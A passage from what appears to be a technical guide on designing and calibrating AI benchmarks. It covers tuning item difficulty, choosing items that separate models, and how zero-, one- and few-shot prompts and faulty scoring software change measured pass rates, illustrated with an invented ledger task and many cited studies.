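In eight of the nine cases in the table, the gap was larger on new items than in the search. This is expected when the smallest of ten gaps is chosen. A setting can have a small gap because its true pass rate is close to the target, or because luck pushed its score towards the target. Choosing the smallest gap favours both, but the luck does not carry over to new items.

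Suppose a designer has a target pass rate of 50% and tests ten ledger settings on ten items each, but the true pass rate is 65% at every setting. Each batch of ten items has a 15% chance of exactly five passes, so the chance that at least one batch does is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The designer would then measure a gap of zero for a setting that is really 15 points off.

Ten items is a realistic batch size, since Dsouza and colleagues used batches of 10 for the arithmetic task, 30 for the airline task and 250 for the spatial task. Luck has much less effect on a batch of 250, but the spatial gaps also grew on new items. With only three repetitions, it's hard to tell why.

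The designer should therefore report the pass rate from a new batch rather than from the batch used to choose the setting. It also helps to fit a single curve to the results of all ten rounds and read the setting off it, as in the ledger example, which used a straight line. The choice then depends less on chance variation in any one batch.

### Aiming for separation

One model's pass rate doesn't directly measure whether a benchmark separates several models, so some designers compare two or more models in the tuning loop.

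*CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tunes the difficulty of command-line tasks used to train AI agents. One agent writes a task and checks that it can solve it, and then other models attempt it. The system uses one of two rules to decide whether to keep the task. The first requires that, of three different models, at least one passes and at least one fails. The second requires a stronger model to pass and a weaker one to fail. If the task doesn't meet the rule, the writing agent reads transcripts of the attempts, revises the instructions, files or tests, and sends the task back for another round, up to a limit of 50.

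Under the second rule, only 19% of tasks had the right result in the first round, although the writing agent had already solved all of them. Most often, both models passed. With revisions, the share that had reached the right result rose to 54% within five rounds and 93% within twenty, and the system eventually kept 96% of the tasks.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that some of that improvement could be luck, because each model makes only one attempt per round. The table shows how often a single attempt by each of two models would meet the rule for an invented ledger item, if the attempts are independent. The last column is for the looser rule that the next system uses.

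| Stronger model's pass rate | Weaker model's pass rate | Stronger passes, weaker fails | Exactly one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 18% |

In the last row, the models are equally good and the item is easy for both. The item meets the rule in only 9% of rounds, but it has an 85% chance of meeting it at least once in twenty rounds. Repeating the attempts before keeping a task would remove most such cases but would take more compute.

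The tasks were nevertheless useful for training. Meng and colleagues trained the same model on four sets of 1,300 tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 17.6% after training on tasks made without solver feedback, and 24.0% after training on tasks made with feedback from one solver but no rule to meet. With the two rules, it scored 29.2% and 30.7%. This shows that the rules select better training tasks. But a good training task isn't necessarily a good benchmark item, and Meng and colleagues didn't test how well the tasks rank other models.

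*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can write questions that separate two other models. The asking model may put four trial questions to the two solvers, and then has to write a mathematics question that exactly one of them answers correctly. To get the correct answer, another model solves the question three times, and the attempt counts only if all three answers agree. Each asking model has ten attempts at each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 solvers.

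The best asking model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 44.9% of attempts, compared with about 37% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B and 25% for the weakest model. The weaker asking models failed mostly by writing questions that were too easy. Gemini did best when one solver was small and the other large, and worst when both were strong, because it then had to write a very hard question that fell within a narrow range.

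An attempt counts as a success when exactly one of the two solvers answers correctly, even if it is the weaker one. As the second row of the table shows, a question that two equally good solvers each answer correctly half of the time will produce a success in 50% of attempts, which is more often than Gemini succeeded. A success is therefore weak evidence that a question separates the two solvers, and a designer would have to run both on the question several times before using it in a benchmark.

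### Scoring separation directly

Designers can also define separation as a number and search for the items or topics that maximize it. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) did this for whole topics, defining separability as the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. The five invented ledger models have a separability of 22.6 points at d = 40, where their mean score is 49.2%, and 0.6 points at d = 2.

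AutoBencher used GPT-4 to propose topics, such as events in a particular war, and to write 50 questions on each from sources like Wikipedia. It gave each topic a total score:

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Novelty is high when the models' ranking on the topic differs from what their results on older benchmarks would predict. The factor of 10 compensates for the small separability values.

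Compared with existing tests, separability rose from 3.1 to 4.2 points in history, from 1.1 to 2.6 in economics and from 2.0 to 3.1 in science. In mathematics, it fell from 17.8 to 12.2 points, while difficulty and novelty rose. The gains were probably modest partly because the search optimized only for difficulty. Measuring separability requires running every model, so Li and colleagues used it only at the end, to choose among topics the search had already found. Rewarding novelty is also risky, because wrong answer keys and noise can produce unexpected rankings.

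*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) scores individual items in tests of safety, privacy and similar behaviour. An item's separability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass it. This is 0.25 when half of the models pass and zero when all of them pass or all fail. When the program chooses items for the final benchmark, it gives separability more weight than difficulty, variety or distance from existing questions.

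This formula measures how much models disagree on an item, regardless of which models pass. In the previous section's example, two of the five ledger models solved each of three items. Each item has a separability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, whether the two strongest models solved it or the two weakest. An item with a wrong answer key can therefore have high separability. Catching such items requires checking the answer key or the item-rest correlation.

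Deniz and colleagues take more care than most to avoid choosing items that only suit the models used to choose them. One group of small models guides the writing of items, a second group supplies the values of p, and a third, which includes the frontier models, produces the final ranking. The choice of the first group seems to matter little. When they regenerated the safety benchmark with stronger models in place of the small ones in that group, the final ranking was almost the same (rank correlation 0.93).

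They also tested whether the scoring chose better items than random selection, by counting the pairs of models whose scores differed by more than one point. On safety, 85% of pairs differed by that much with random items, 94% with items chosen by the scoring, and 93% with items chosen by difficulty alone. On a test of factual accuracy, the share was 82% with random items and 86% with either of the other methods. Difficulty alone may have worked about as well because most models passed most of the candidate items. In such a pool, models usually disagree more on harder items, so the two methods choose similar ones. In a pool that was too hard, choosing by difficulty would favour items that every model fails.

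### Asking a model how hard an item is

All of these methods require many runs. Having a language model read each item and label its difficulty would take much less compute, but GPT-4o did this poorly in one test. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, gave it 1,825 programming problems from LeetCode, a website that labels its problems Easy, Medium or Hard. GPT-4o matched the website's label 38% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. It labelled 321 of the 385 Hard problems Easy and only 21 Hard.

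They then had GPT-4o write 385 new Hard problems, removed any comments about difficulty, and asked it to label their difficulty. It labelled 384 Medium and one Hard. GPT-4o was therefore inconsistent, but nobody ran a solver on the problems, so we can't tell whether it wrote problems that were too easy or mislabelled hard ones.

The test was also unfavourable to GPT-4o. Tabib and Deedar withheld numerical information such as input size limits, which often determine how clever a solution has to be. A conventional classifier matched 86% of the labels, but it had access to those numbers and to the measured pass rate of submitted solutions. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

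Dsouza and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence, because they used newer models and checked the difficulty by running o4-mini. Besides running the full loop, they asked the three designer models to choose settings for a target without feedback. These settings missed the target by an average of 12 to 45 points. Claude Opus 4.1 did clearly better than random settings on the arithmetic and airline tasks, but none of the three models did so on the spatial task. GPT-5 missed the spatial targets by an average of 45 points, compared with 25 for random settings. After ten rounds of feedback, it missed them by about 5.

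## What do zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot runs reveal about a task?

A pass rate depends on the prompt as well as the items, so a designer can learn about a task by changing only the prompt. A zero-shot run tests whether the instructions are enough on their own. A one-shot run tests whether one solved example clarifies the answer format or an unstated convention. A few-shot run tests whether several examples convey a rule that the instructions omit.

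Suppose the designer of the invented ledger adds a fee of 1, which the sender pays on every transfer, but leaves it out of the template. No solver could reliably find the intended balances from the zero-shot prompt. A one-shot prompt might include this example:

> A holds 30, B holds 5. Move 10 from A to B. Balance of A: 19

The example shows that the answer is a bare number and that A loses more than the 10 it sends. But the extra 1 could be a flat fee or 10% of the transfer. A second example settles this:

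> A holds 50, B holds 5. Move 20 from A to B. Balance of A: 29

With a 10% fee, A would have 28. Both examples still fit a fee that only A pays, or one that applies only to transfers of 10 or more, and no number of examples could exclude every such rule. One example is often enough to show a format, but showing a rule may take several. Stating the rule in the instructions would be more reliable.

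When examples raise a score, the designer can test whether their correct answers mattered by replacing them with random ones. The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that randomly labelled examples still recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. A model can't learn the connection between question and answer from random labels, so the examples must have helped in some other way, such as by showing which answers are allowed. The experiments used base models, which have only learned to continue text. Models trained to follow instructions probably need this kind of help less.

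In the ledger task, the same control would replace the example balances with random numbers. If scores still rose as much as with correct balances, the examples probably conveyed only the format. A drop would be harder to interpret, because a model may try to make sense of the false balances.

### Four patterns and their rival explanations

The table gives invented pass rates for ledger items with zero, one and four examples in the prompt.

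| Pattern | Pass rates | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 8, 61, 63% | The instructions omit a format or convention, or the examples give away answers to test items | State the convention and rerun zero-shot; search the test set for the examples |
| Flat and low | 3, 4, 3% | The items are too hard, the verifier or answer key is wrong, or the examples don't show what is missing | Try a small d; spell out the method; read the failed replies |
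| Flat and high | 94, 95, 94% | The instructions are enough, the items are too easy to show a change, or the model has memorized them | Raise d; generate new items |
| Falling | 62, 55, 48% | The examples mislead the model, the longer prompt leaves less room for reasoning, or the draw of examples was unlucky | Draw other examples; count replies that were cut off |

If scores are low without examples and rise when examples are added, the designer can write the suspected convention into the instructions and run the zero-shot condition again. If the model now scores about 60%, the original instructions were incomplete and the new sentence should stay. If it still scores 8%, the examples helped in some other way, possibly by giving away the answers.

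A flat pattern is the hardest to interpret. The instructions may have been complete, or the examples may have failed to supply what was missing. The examples may also have helped on some items and hurt on others, so the designer should count how many items changed in each direction.

Passing with examples in the prompt shows that a solver can find an accepted answer from the instructions and examples together. In the ledger task with the unstated fee, a model might solve 60% of the items after seeing four examples, but the zero-shot prompt would still lack the fee rule. If the designer publishes the benchmark with that zero-shot prompt, the few-shot passes are no evidence that anyone can solve it.

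A model's failure with examples doesn't show that a task is unsolvable. Examples may clarify the rules of a solvable ledger task with 400 transfers, but the model still has to apply every transfer.

### How to compare the conditions fairly

The examples should come from the same generator as the test items but not from the test set. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on two synthetic tasks of 100 prompts each. In one, symbolic pattern completion, the model continues a string such as DYDYDY, and the ten examples came from the same file as the test prompts. If the scoring included those ten, a model that otherwise solved 60% could gain about 4 points by copying their answers.

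In Chakraborty and colleagues' other task, ambiguous reasoning, the model must choose which of two meanings of a word fits a hint. The 100 prompts are 20 items, each repeated five times. If the examples were drawn from these prompts, removing them from the test set would still leave copies of the same items. Ten prompts drawn at random would cover about eight of the 20. They avoided this problem by using examples that showed only the answer format. A designer with a generator can draw the examples from separate seeds and then check that none matches a test item.

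Every condition should use the same test items, so the paired statistics for comparing two models also work for comparing two prompts. The designer should also count format errors separately from wrong answers. Suppose a zero-shot run on 100 ledger items gives 55 correct replies, 30 with the right balance in a format the verifier rejects, and 15 with the wrong balance. With one example in the prompt, the counts become 84, 1 and 15. The score rises by 29 points, but the model finds the right balance 85 times in both runs.

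*PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, separately counts programs that pass, fail the tests, time out, stop with an error or do not compile, and replies that contain no code. Adding one example to the prompt changed no model's results by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For C programs, the share that failed the tests fell by 0.02, and the share that did not compile rose by the same amount. This shift is tiny and may be chance, but the pass rate alone would not have shown it, because it stayed the same.

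Token budgets should also be equal. If a single limit of 8,000 tokens covers both prompt and reply, four worked examples of 500 tokens each use a quarter of it, leaving less room for reasoning. Limiting only the reply avoids this, as long as the model's context window can hold both the prompt and the reply.

The designer must also decide how to score replies that were cut off or never arrived. *nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026), a collection of tests for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning, treats these as missing data rather than wrong answers. Nanda recommends reporting two scores, one that counts invalid replies as wrong and one that leaves them out. Suppose a zero-shot run has 60 correct, 25 wrong and 15 invalid replies, which gives scores of 60% and 71%. A one-shot run with 68 correct and 32 wrong replies scores 68% by both methods, so it is 8 points better than the zero-shot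 run if invalid replies count as wrong and 3 points worse if they are left out. The designer can't tell from these runs whether the example helped the model solve the items.

### Which example, and in what order?

A one-shot run uses one particular example, and a different one might have given a different result. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, measured how much this matters for eight models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They used eight language datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. For each model and dataset, they did the following:

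1. Draw 20 examples at random from the training data.
2. Put them in a random order.
3. Test the model with the first example, then with the first two, and so on up to all 20.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are results for 20 orders.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with new draws, for five draws in all.

This gave 100 orderings for each model and dataset. Within an ordering, each new run adds one example without changing or moving the earlier ones.

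For nearly all models and datasets, one-shot accuracy ranged from much better to much worse than zero-shot accuracy, depending on the example. Average accuracy rose mainly over the first eight examples and then levelled off, as earlier studies had found, but accuracy for individual orderings kept jumping up and down through 20 examples. A designer who tests one fixed set of examples in one order gets one of these erratic results, not the average.

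Suppose a model scores 55% zero-shot on the invented ledger, and five randomly drawn examples, each used alone, give 44, 58, 61, 39 and 63%. A designer who tried only one example could report a gain of 8 points or a loss of 16, depending on which one it was. The average is 53%, with a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of example alone. So there is no good evidence that a typical example helps or hurts, although individual examples may do either.

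Choosing examples that have done well before may not solve the problem. Schoch and Ji tried this with Llama 2 13B on one dataset, using the six examples with the highest average accuracy. The results depended less on the order and number of examples, but randomly chosen examples gave higher accuracy when the prompt had more than one. Llama 2 13B is small and old by current standards. Schoch and Ji expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any.

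Reporting the best result from several prompts is also a problem because luck inflates it, as it does when a designer picks the best of ten generator settings. The best score is useful for choosing a prompt, but *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, compares models by the best score each achieved on a dataset.

### One example against two in DatalogBench

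Datalog is a programming language that derives new facts from known ones by applying rules. Given a list of direct roads between towns, for example, two rules are enough to derive every pair of towns with a route between them. *DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 tasks in which a model reads a question in English and writes a Datalog program to answer it. An example in this benchmark pairs a small set of input facts with the facts the program should derive from them, and contains no Datalog code. The ledger equivalent would be asking for a program that applies transfers and providing one list of transfers with its final balances.

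Li and colleagues' comparison follows most of the rules above. They score each program on inputs that were not in the prompt, so a program that only reproduces the example fails. Even when coding agents could test their programs on the example, about one in eight of the programs that handled it perfectly made errors on the other inputs. Every model has a limit of 32,768 output tokens, and a reply that reaches it without a program counts as a failure. They also report compilation failures separately from programs that compile but derive the wrong facts. They run each condition three times and compare the conditions task by task.

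The six models tested include one DeepSeek model counted twice, with and without reasoning. When the prompt listed only the names and data types of the input and output tables, the average zero-shot score was 52.9%. Adding one example raised it by 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 10.6. When the prompt also described each table in words, adding an example raised the score by 5.7 points. The descriptions added only about 1.4 points, with an interval that included zero.

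The example may have helped by settling what an ambiguous question meant. Three outside reviewers read 24 task specifications, and at least one reviewer thought the intended answer was underdetermined in 11 of them. If the example helped in this way, the gain should be larger on those 11 tasks than on the other 13, but 24 tasks are probably too few to tell.

Li and colleagues then wrote a second example for 40 tasks sampled across subject areas and levels of complexity. They ran the same models on these tasks with one example and with two. The second example raised scores by an average of 1.7 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 4.9. The changes for individual models ranged from −0.8 to +5.8 points, and every model's interval included zero.

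This result measures only the benefit of adding a second example, so it does not show that examples have no effect. The prompts in both conditions already contained one example, and adding that first example had raised scores by about 7 points. The interval for the second example is compatible with a gain of 4.9 points, about 70% of what the first added.

The experiment was also too small to detect a modest gain. Half the width of the interval is 3.2 points, so the standard error is about 1.6. With the factor of 2.8 for 80% power, the smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect is about 4.6 points. A true gain of 2 points would have reached statistical significance less than a quarter of the time. Detecting a gain that small would take about 210 tasks, more than the benchmark contains.

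An average change near zero can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. The DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 49.2% with either one or two examples, but the interval for the difference ran from −7.5 to 6.7 points. The interval could not be that wide if every task had the same result in both conditions, so the model did better on some tasks and worse on others. Some of those changes may be due to randomness between runs. The experiment supports the conclusion that these particular second examples raised the average score of these models by less than about 5 points.

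### Scores at chance

Chakraborty and colleagues compared prompts with 0, 1, 5 and 10 examples. On ambiguous reasoning, Mistral-7B rose from 80% with no examples to 91% with ten, and Qwen-14B rose from 66% to 76%, but several other models stayed the same or got worse. Since the task has only 20 distinct items, Mistral's gain of 11 correct answers could come from as few as three items.

Qwen-0.5B and LLaMA-3B both scored 48% in all four conditions. Option A is correct in 48% of the prompts, so a model that always answers A would get the same score. A designer can check for this by counting each model's answers. If both models always answered A, their scores don't show whether the examples made the hints easier to understand. Mistral's 91% shows that the task is largely solvable.

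On pattern completion, scores mostly rose with examples, though not always steadily. This is hard to interpret because the scoring gives partial credit for the right symbols in any order. For example, the next three symbols after DYDYDY are DYD. A reply of YDY is wrong in every position but scores 0.67, because two of its three symbols can be matched with symbols in the answer. Examples could therefore raise the score by showing the model how many symbols to write, even if it never learned to continue the pattern.

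The lowest meaningful score on a test can be higher than random guessing would earn. Always answering B in ambiguous reasoning, for example, would earn 52%. Nanda's collection therefore has a declared floor for each difficulty level of each test, listed in *The NCRI domains*, its guide to the tests. In one test, which resembles the ledger, the model starts with a number, applies a list of conditional steps and gives the result, which is always between 1 and 20. A random guess would be right 5% of the time, but the declared floor at the hardest of the three original levels is 28.6% (4 of 14 items), which a model could score by always giving the most common answer.

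The floor goes into the item response curve as its lower limit, c. A model whose ability equals a level's difficulty would pass half the items if c were zero, but with c = 0.286 it passes 0.286 + 0.714/2, or about 64%. A score of 64% therefore represents less ability on this level than on an equally difficult level with no guessing floor.

Nanda also adds a harder level only if at least two models score significantly above the floor. On a level with 20 items and a floor of 10%, each of the two needs at least five correct answers. Twelve of 24 candidate levels met this condition. The condition is less strict than it looks, because any two of the 35 strongest models can satisfy it. If each model answered correctly 10% of the time by luck, at least two would reach five correct answers about 45% of the time. If they guessed evenly among 20 numbers, this would almost never happen.

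Each item in the collection comes after 1, 2, 3 or 10 solved examples, depending on the test. Nanda labels the examples in the data files and does not score them. The instructions also state the answer format. Every model gets the same examples. This makes the ranking fair, but it doesn't show how much the examples help. The arithmetic test has ten examples and the conditional-steps test has one, so part of any difference in difficulty between them could come from the examples.

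### Spelling out the method

When scores are low in every condition, Bercovich suggests testing whether the verifier is fair by temporarily over-specifying the instructions, naming the method and adding hints. If the verifier then accepts the model's answer, the difficulty was in choosing the approach, and the verifier is fair to the named method, though it may still be unfair to others. If the model still fails, the designer should look harder at the verifier.

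For the ledger with the unstated fee, the over-specified instructions could say:

> Write down every balance after each transfer. The sender pays a fee of 1 each time. Give the final balance in digits, with no decimal point.

The designer should try this on items with two or three transfers, which the model can certainly work through. At d = 400, the model could follow the method and still make an arithmetic mistake, so a failure would reveal little about the verifier.

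Examples are less suitable for this test because the model has to infer the method from them, so a failure may only mean that it inferred the wrong one. Examples can also hide a faulty verifier, such as the earlier one that stores "25.0" and rejects "25". If the examples come from the same generator, their answers will also end in ".0". The model will probably copy that format, and the few-shot score will look normal. With the instructions above instead of examples, the model would answer "25" and fail on an item with only two transfers, which would lead the designer to the fault.

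Bercovich recommends a similar check when an author and a reviewer disagree about whether a task leaves out something necessary. They can add the disputed fact to the instructions and see how the pass rate changes. If the pass rate on a ledger task rises from 0 to 95% once the prompt mentions the fee, the task was testing whether the model could guess the fee rather than keep track of the balances. The designer should leave the fee in the prompt and raise d to make the task hard again.

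## When do in-context examples raise scores?

Few-shot prompting became popular after the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which rarely used more than 100 examples. By 2024, some context windows could hold hundreds or thousands of examples, and researchers at Google DeepMind reported further gains on many tasks from using that many.

Developers of reasoning models then began to advise against examples. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it warned that few-shot prompts consistently made the model perform worse. It recommended describing the problem and the output format instead. OpenAI gave milder advice for its reasoning models, suggesting that users start without examples and add some only if needed.

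Even a large number of examples doesn't always help. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), few-shot prompts had their highest average accuracy, 77.83%, with 200 examples, but accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no few-shot prompt beat the zero-shot score of 90.0%.

The effect of in-context examples on scores depends partly on what they add to the prompt. They can show the answer format, how to use a set of labels, a rule missing from the instructions, or a method for solving the problem.

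### When the scorer looks in the wrong place

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples, which show the reasoning as well as the answer, still help with mathematics in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, which typically take three or four simple steps, and 5,000 high-school competition problems from MATH. They mainly tested open models from 2024: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Ministral 8B. In every prompt, with or without examples, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

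With widely used scoring software, the models did better on GSM8K with examples than without. But the software took the last number in the reply as the answer, even though the models were instructed to put their answer in a box. A model that put the right number in the box and then mentioned another number got no credit. When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the box, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores.

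They also masked parts of the examples to see which parts had raised scores under the faulty software. They replaced the questions with "xxx", then the questions and solutions, and finally everything. Scores fell at each step. Examples that kept only the phrase "So the answer is ..." still helped, even though they contained no mathematics. Masking that phrase too returned scores to the zero-shot level. The examples had therefore raised scores largely by getting models to write answers that the software could find.

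A verifier that misreads correct replies can ruin a calibration. Suppose a model finds the right balance for 60% of the invented ledgers, with or without examples, and the verifier takes the last number in each reply as the answer. With examples, the model always ends with the balance. Without them, it ends half of its correct replies with a remark such as "after all 40 transfers", so the verifier takes 40 as the answer and marks the reply wrong. The model then scores 60% few-shot and 30% zero-shot.

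The designer might conclude that the examples taught the model to track balances, and that the ledgers are hard. To get a zero-shot score of 50%, the designer would have to make the ledgers so easy that the model solved every one. An equally able model that always ends its reply with the balance would score 60% on the original ledgers, so the benchmark would appear to show a difference in ability between two models that differ only in style. The designer could correct all of this by fixing the verifier and rescoring the saved replies, without running the models again.

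Some zero-shot failures come from the model rather than the scorer. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a 500-item benchmark on clock and calendar time, reports that a Llama model failed zero-shot because it repeated the prompt instead of answering. It scored 36.8% with two examples and 42.2% with eight. Most of that rise probably came from the model starting to answer. Gemma-2-9B's score also rose, from 12.0% to 36.8% with two examples and 41.4% with eight. In several settings, many replies had the right format but the wrong answer, so format was not the only difficulty.

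### Worked solutions

Cheng and colleagues at first corrected only the zero-shot scores, so their comparison favoured zero-shot prompts. They then corrected the scores in every condition and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, such as picking at random or preferring solutions with many steps. Most few-shot scores were equal to or lower than the zero-shot scores. With four or six examples, one method beat zero-shot on GSM8K by about 0.2 points, or roughly three problems. On MATH, nearly every few-shot condition scored lower than zero-shot.

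They also published the overlap in errors for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The model failed 91 problems both with and without eight examples, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. Its accuracy was therefore about 86% in both conditions, although the result changed on 183 problems. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about 2 points either way, so the examples could have had a small effect on average, but not a large one.

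In another test, Cheng and colleagues damaged the worked examples for three Qwen2.5 models by replacing half of the text with "XXX", shuffling the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy barely fell in most settings. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, which is too strong as a general claim. The Llama model made different mistakes in the two conditions, and chance did not cause the differences because the model always chose the most probable next token. The examples affected its answers but helped about as often as they hurt.

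The solutions in the examples may have been too simple for these models, so Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally worked better than the originals, and Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with none. But zero-shot prompts, which were much shorter, usually did about as well.

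Worked examples can also lower scores. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts on GSM8K with prompts that contained human-written solutions. Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 83.8% zero-shot and at most 74.1% with the solutions. A Qwen model scored 88.6% zero-shot and at most 83.4% with them. Scores fell with every answer-extraction method, so a faulty scorer is an unlikely explanation.

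Examples that give only answers can lower scores on some tasks and raise them on others. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, used three such examples per prompt. Scores in mathematics and science were notably lower than without examples, possibly because the examples led models to answer without working through the problem. Most models improved on question answering and summarization, probably because they needed to see the format.

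Weaker models can still benefit from worked solutions. With the corrected scoring, eight examples clearly helped Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. They did not help Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is newer than Qwen 7B but has about a fifth as many parameters, so size alone doesn't determine which models benefit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models' training included so much step-by-step reasoning that they no longer need examples of it. Newer models may also have trained on problems very similar to these, since both test sets had been public since 2021. In that case, the finding might not hold for a newly invented task.

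### Showing how to use the labels

When the answer is a label, in-context examples can show the model where the annotators set the boundaries between labels, which it would otherwise have to guess. Mathematics problems don't require this guess, because everyone agrees on what counts as the right answer.

In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) tested this with five open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The models rated how difficult texts were, for example by school grade. The software allowed only valid labels as the final answer, so examples could not help by fixing the format. When models answered directly, adding one example of each label raised the rank correlation between their ratings and the correct ones by 0.080. When models with a built-in reasoning mode used it, the gain was only 0.016. (What the paper calls "1-shot" means one example per label,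 which is 3 to 13 texts depending on the dataset.)

Label definitions mattered about as much as examples. Removing the definitions from the prompt lowered the correlation from 0.598 to 0.465 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.556 to 0.490 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

*TextReasoningBench*, by Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), compares zero-shot and four-shot prompts on five labelling tasks. The table gives accuracy with no examples and with four, both for direct answers and for answers after step-by-step reasoning.

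| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 87.8, then 88.6% | 86.5, then 88.2% | 78.5, then 86.0% | 84.1, then 85.0% |
| Type of question | 93.0, then 93.6% | 92.6, then 93.6% | 80.2, then 77.2% | 78.9, then 87.0% |
| Positive or negative | 94.5, then 96.0% | 95.2, then 96.2% | 92.1, then 93.8% | 90.6, then 92.8% |
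| Irony | 85.4, then 86.7% | 85.5, then 89.0% | 49.1, then 61.7% | 66.5, then 78.2% |
| Sarcasm | 82.8, then 83.9% | 82.9, then 86.0% | 32.1, then 43.9% | 58.6, then 72.2% |

GPT-5.2 improved in all ten comparisons, mostly by roughly 1 to 3 points. Qwen3-8B improved in nine and gained more than 10 points in four, all on irony and sarcasm, where the labels are least obvious. In the sarcasm set, people labelled their own tweets, so a model has to guess what they meant.

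The sarcasm result also shows that a large gain doesn't necessarily make a model good at the task. There are only two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. Without examples, Qwen3-8B scored 32.1% when it answered directly, which suggests it was applying one label far too often. Four examples raised its score by almost 12 points, but it still did worse than random guessing.

### The same examples, opposite effects

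In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about materials science images. They made 506 from existing sets of labelled images, and GPT-4o wrote the other 994 about figures in published papers. They drew the in-context examples at random from the same source as each test question. The table shows accuracy on the 506 questions made from labelled images.

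| Model | No examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 69.0% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.7% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6% | 42.7% | 76.1% | 78.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 55.9% | 54.9% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.7% | 34.2% | 38.3% | 32.4% | 34.6% |

GPT-4o made most of its gain with the first two examples. With 16, it answered about 108 more questions correctly than with none, and 77 of those came from one task, identifying which of three structures an image of a titanium alloy shows. The examples were other labeled images from the same collection, so they could show GPT-4o what each structure looks like. Some images may also be so alike that GPT-4o could answer by matching them.

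On the 994 questions about published figures, 16 examples raised GPT-4o's score only from 62.6% to 65.2%. Those questions cover many techniques and materials, so a randomly chosen example probably had little to do with the question. Reporting only the rise from 52.2% to 73.5% would therefore exaggerate how much examples help GPT-4o with images of materials.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost about 10 points on the questions where GPT-4o gained 21. Lai and colleagues suggest that the examples added noise or conflicted with what the model had already learned, but they did not test either explanation. Two small LLaVA models stopped giving valid answers with eight or more examples and scored zero, probably because they could not handle the longer prompts.

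The number of examples can determine whether they raise or lower scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 points lower with two examples than with none, and 28 points higher with eight.

### Rules that the model has to infer

An example may supply a rule that the instructions omit, such as the ledger's unstated fee. The first example in DatalogBench may have helped this way. A stronger test would rule out format as an explanation and prevent models from copying the answers in the examples.

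*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle that comes close to this. Fruits occupy the points of a hidden grid, and the model sees a list of the fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. It then sees a few pairs, such as lime and fig, in which the second fruit is two steps to the right of the first. Given another fruit, it has to name the one two steps to its right.

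In this task, a zero-shot prompt already contains the test puzzle's walk and pairs. Each added example is another complete puzzle with the fruits in different places, so its answer doesn't reveal where anything is in the test puzzle. For three Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the experimenters took the fruit with the highest predicted score as the answer, so the models couldn't give a badly formatted reply.

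All three models improved with examples on all five kinds of grid, though the gains shrank as the number of examples approached 32. Examples helped even when they came from a differently shaped grid, which is hard to explain by format or copying.

Matsutani and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict from a model's internal activity which fruits were neighbours on the grid. The program did about equally well with and without examples in the prompt, so the models had already worked out much of the grid from the walk alone. But removing this information from the models' internal activity damaged their predictions more when the prompt had examples. The examples therefore seem to have helped the models use a representation of the grid that they already had.

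This differs from the mathematics results, where models could already turn what they knew into an answer.

### Do stronger models gain less?

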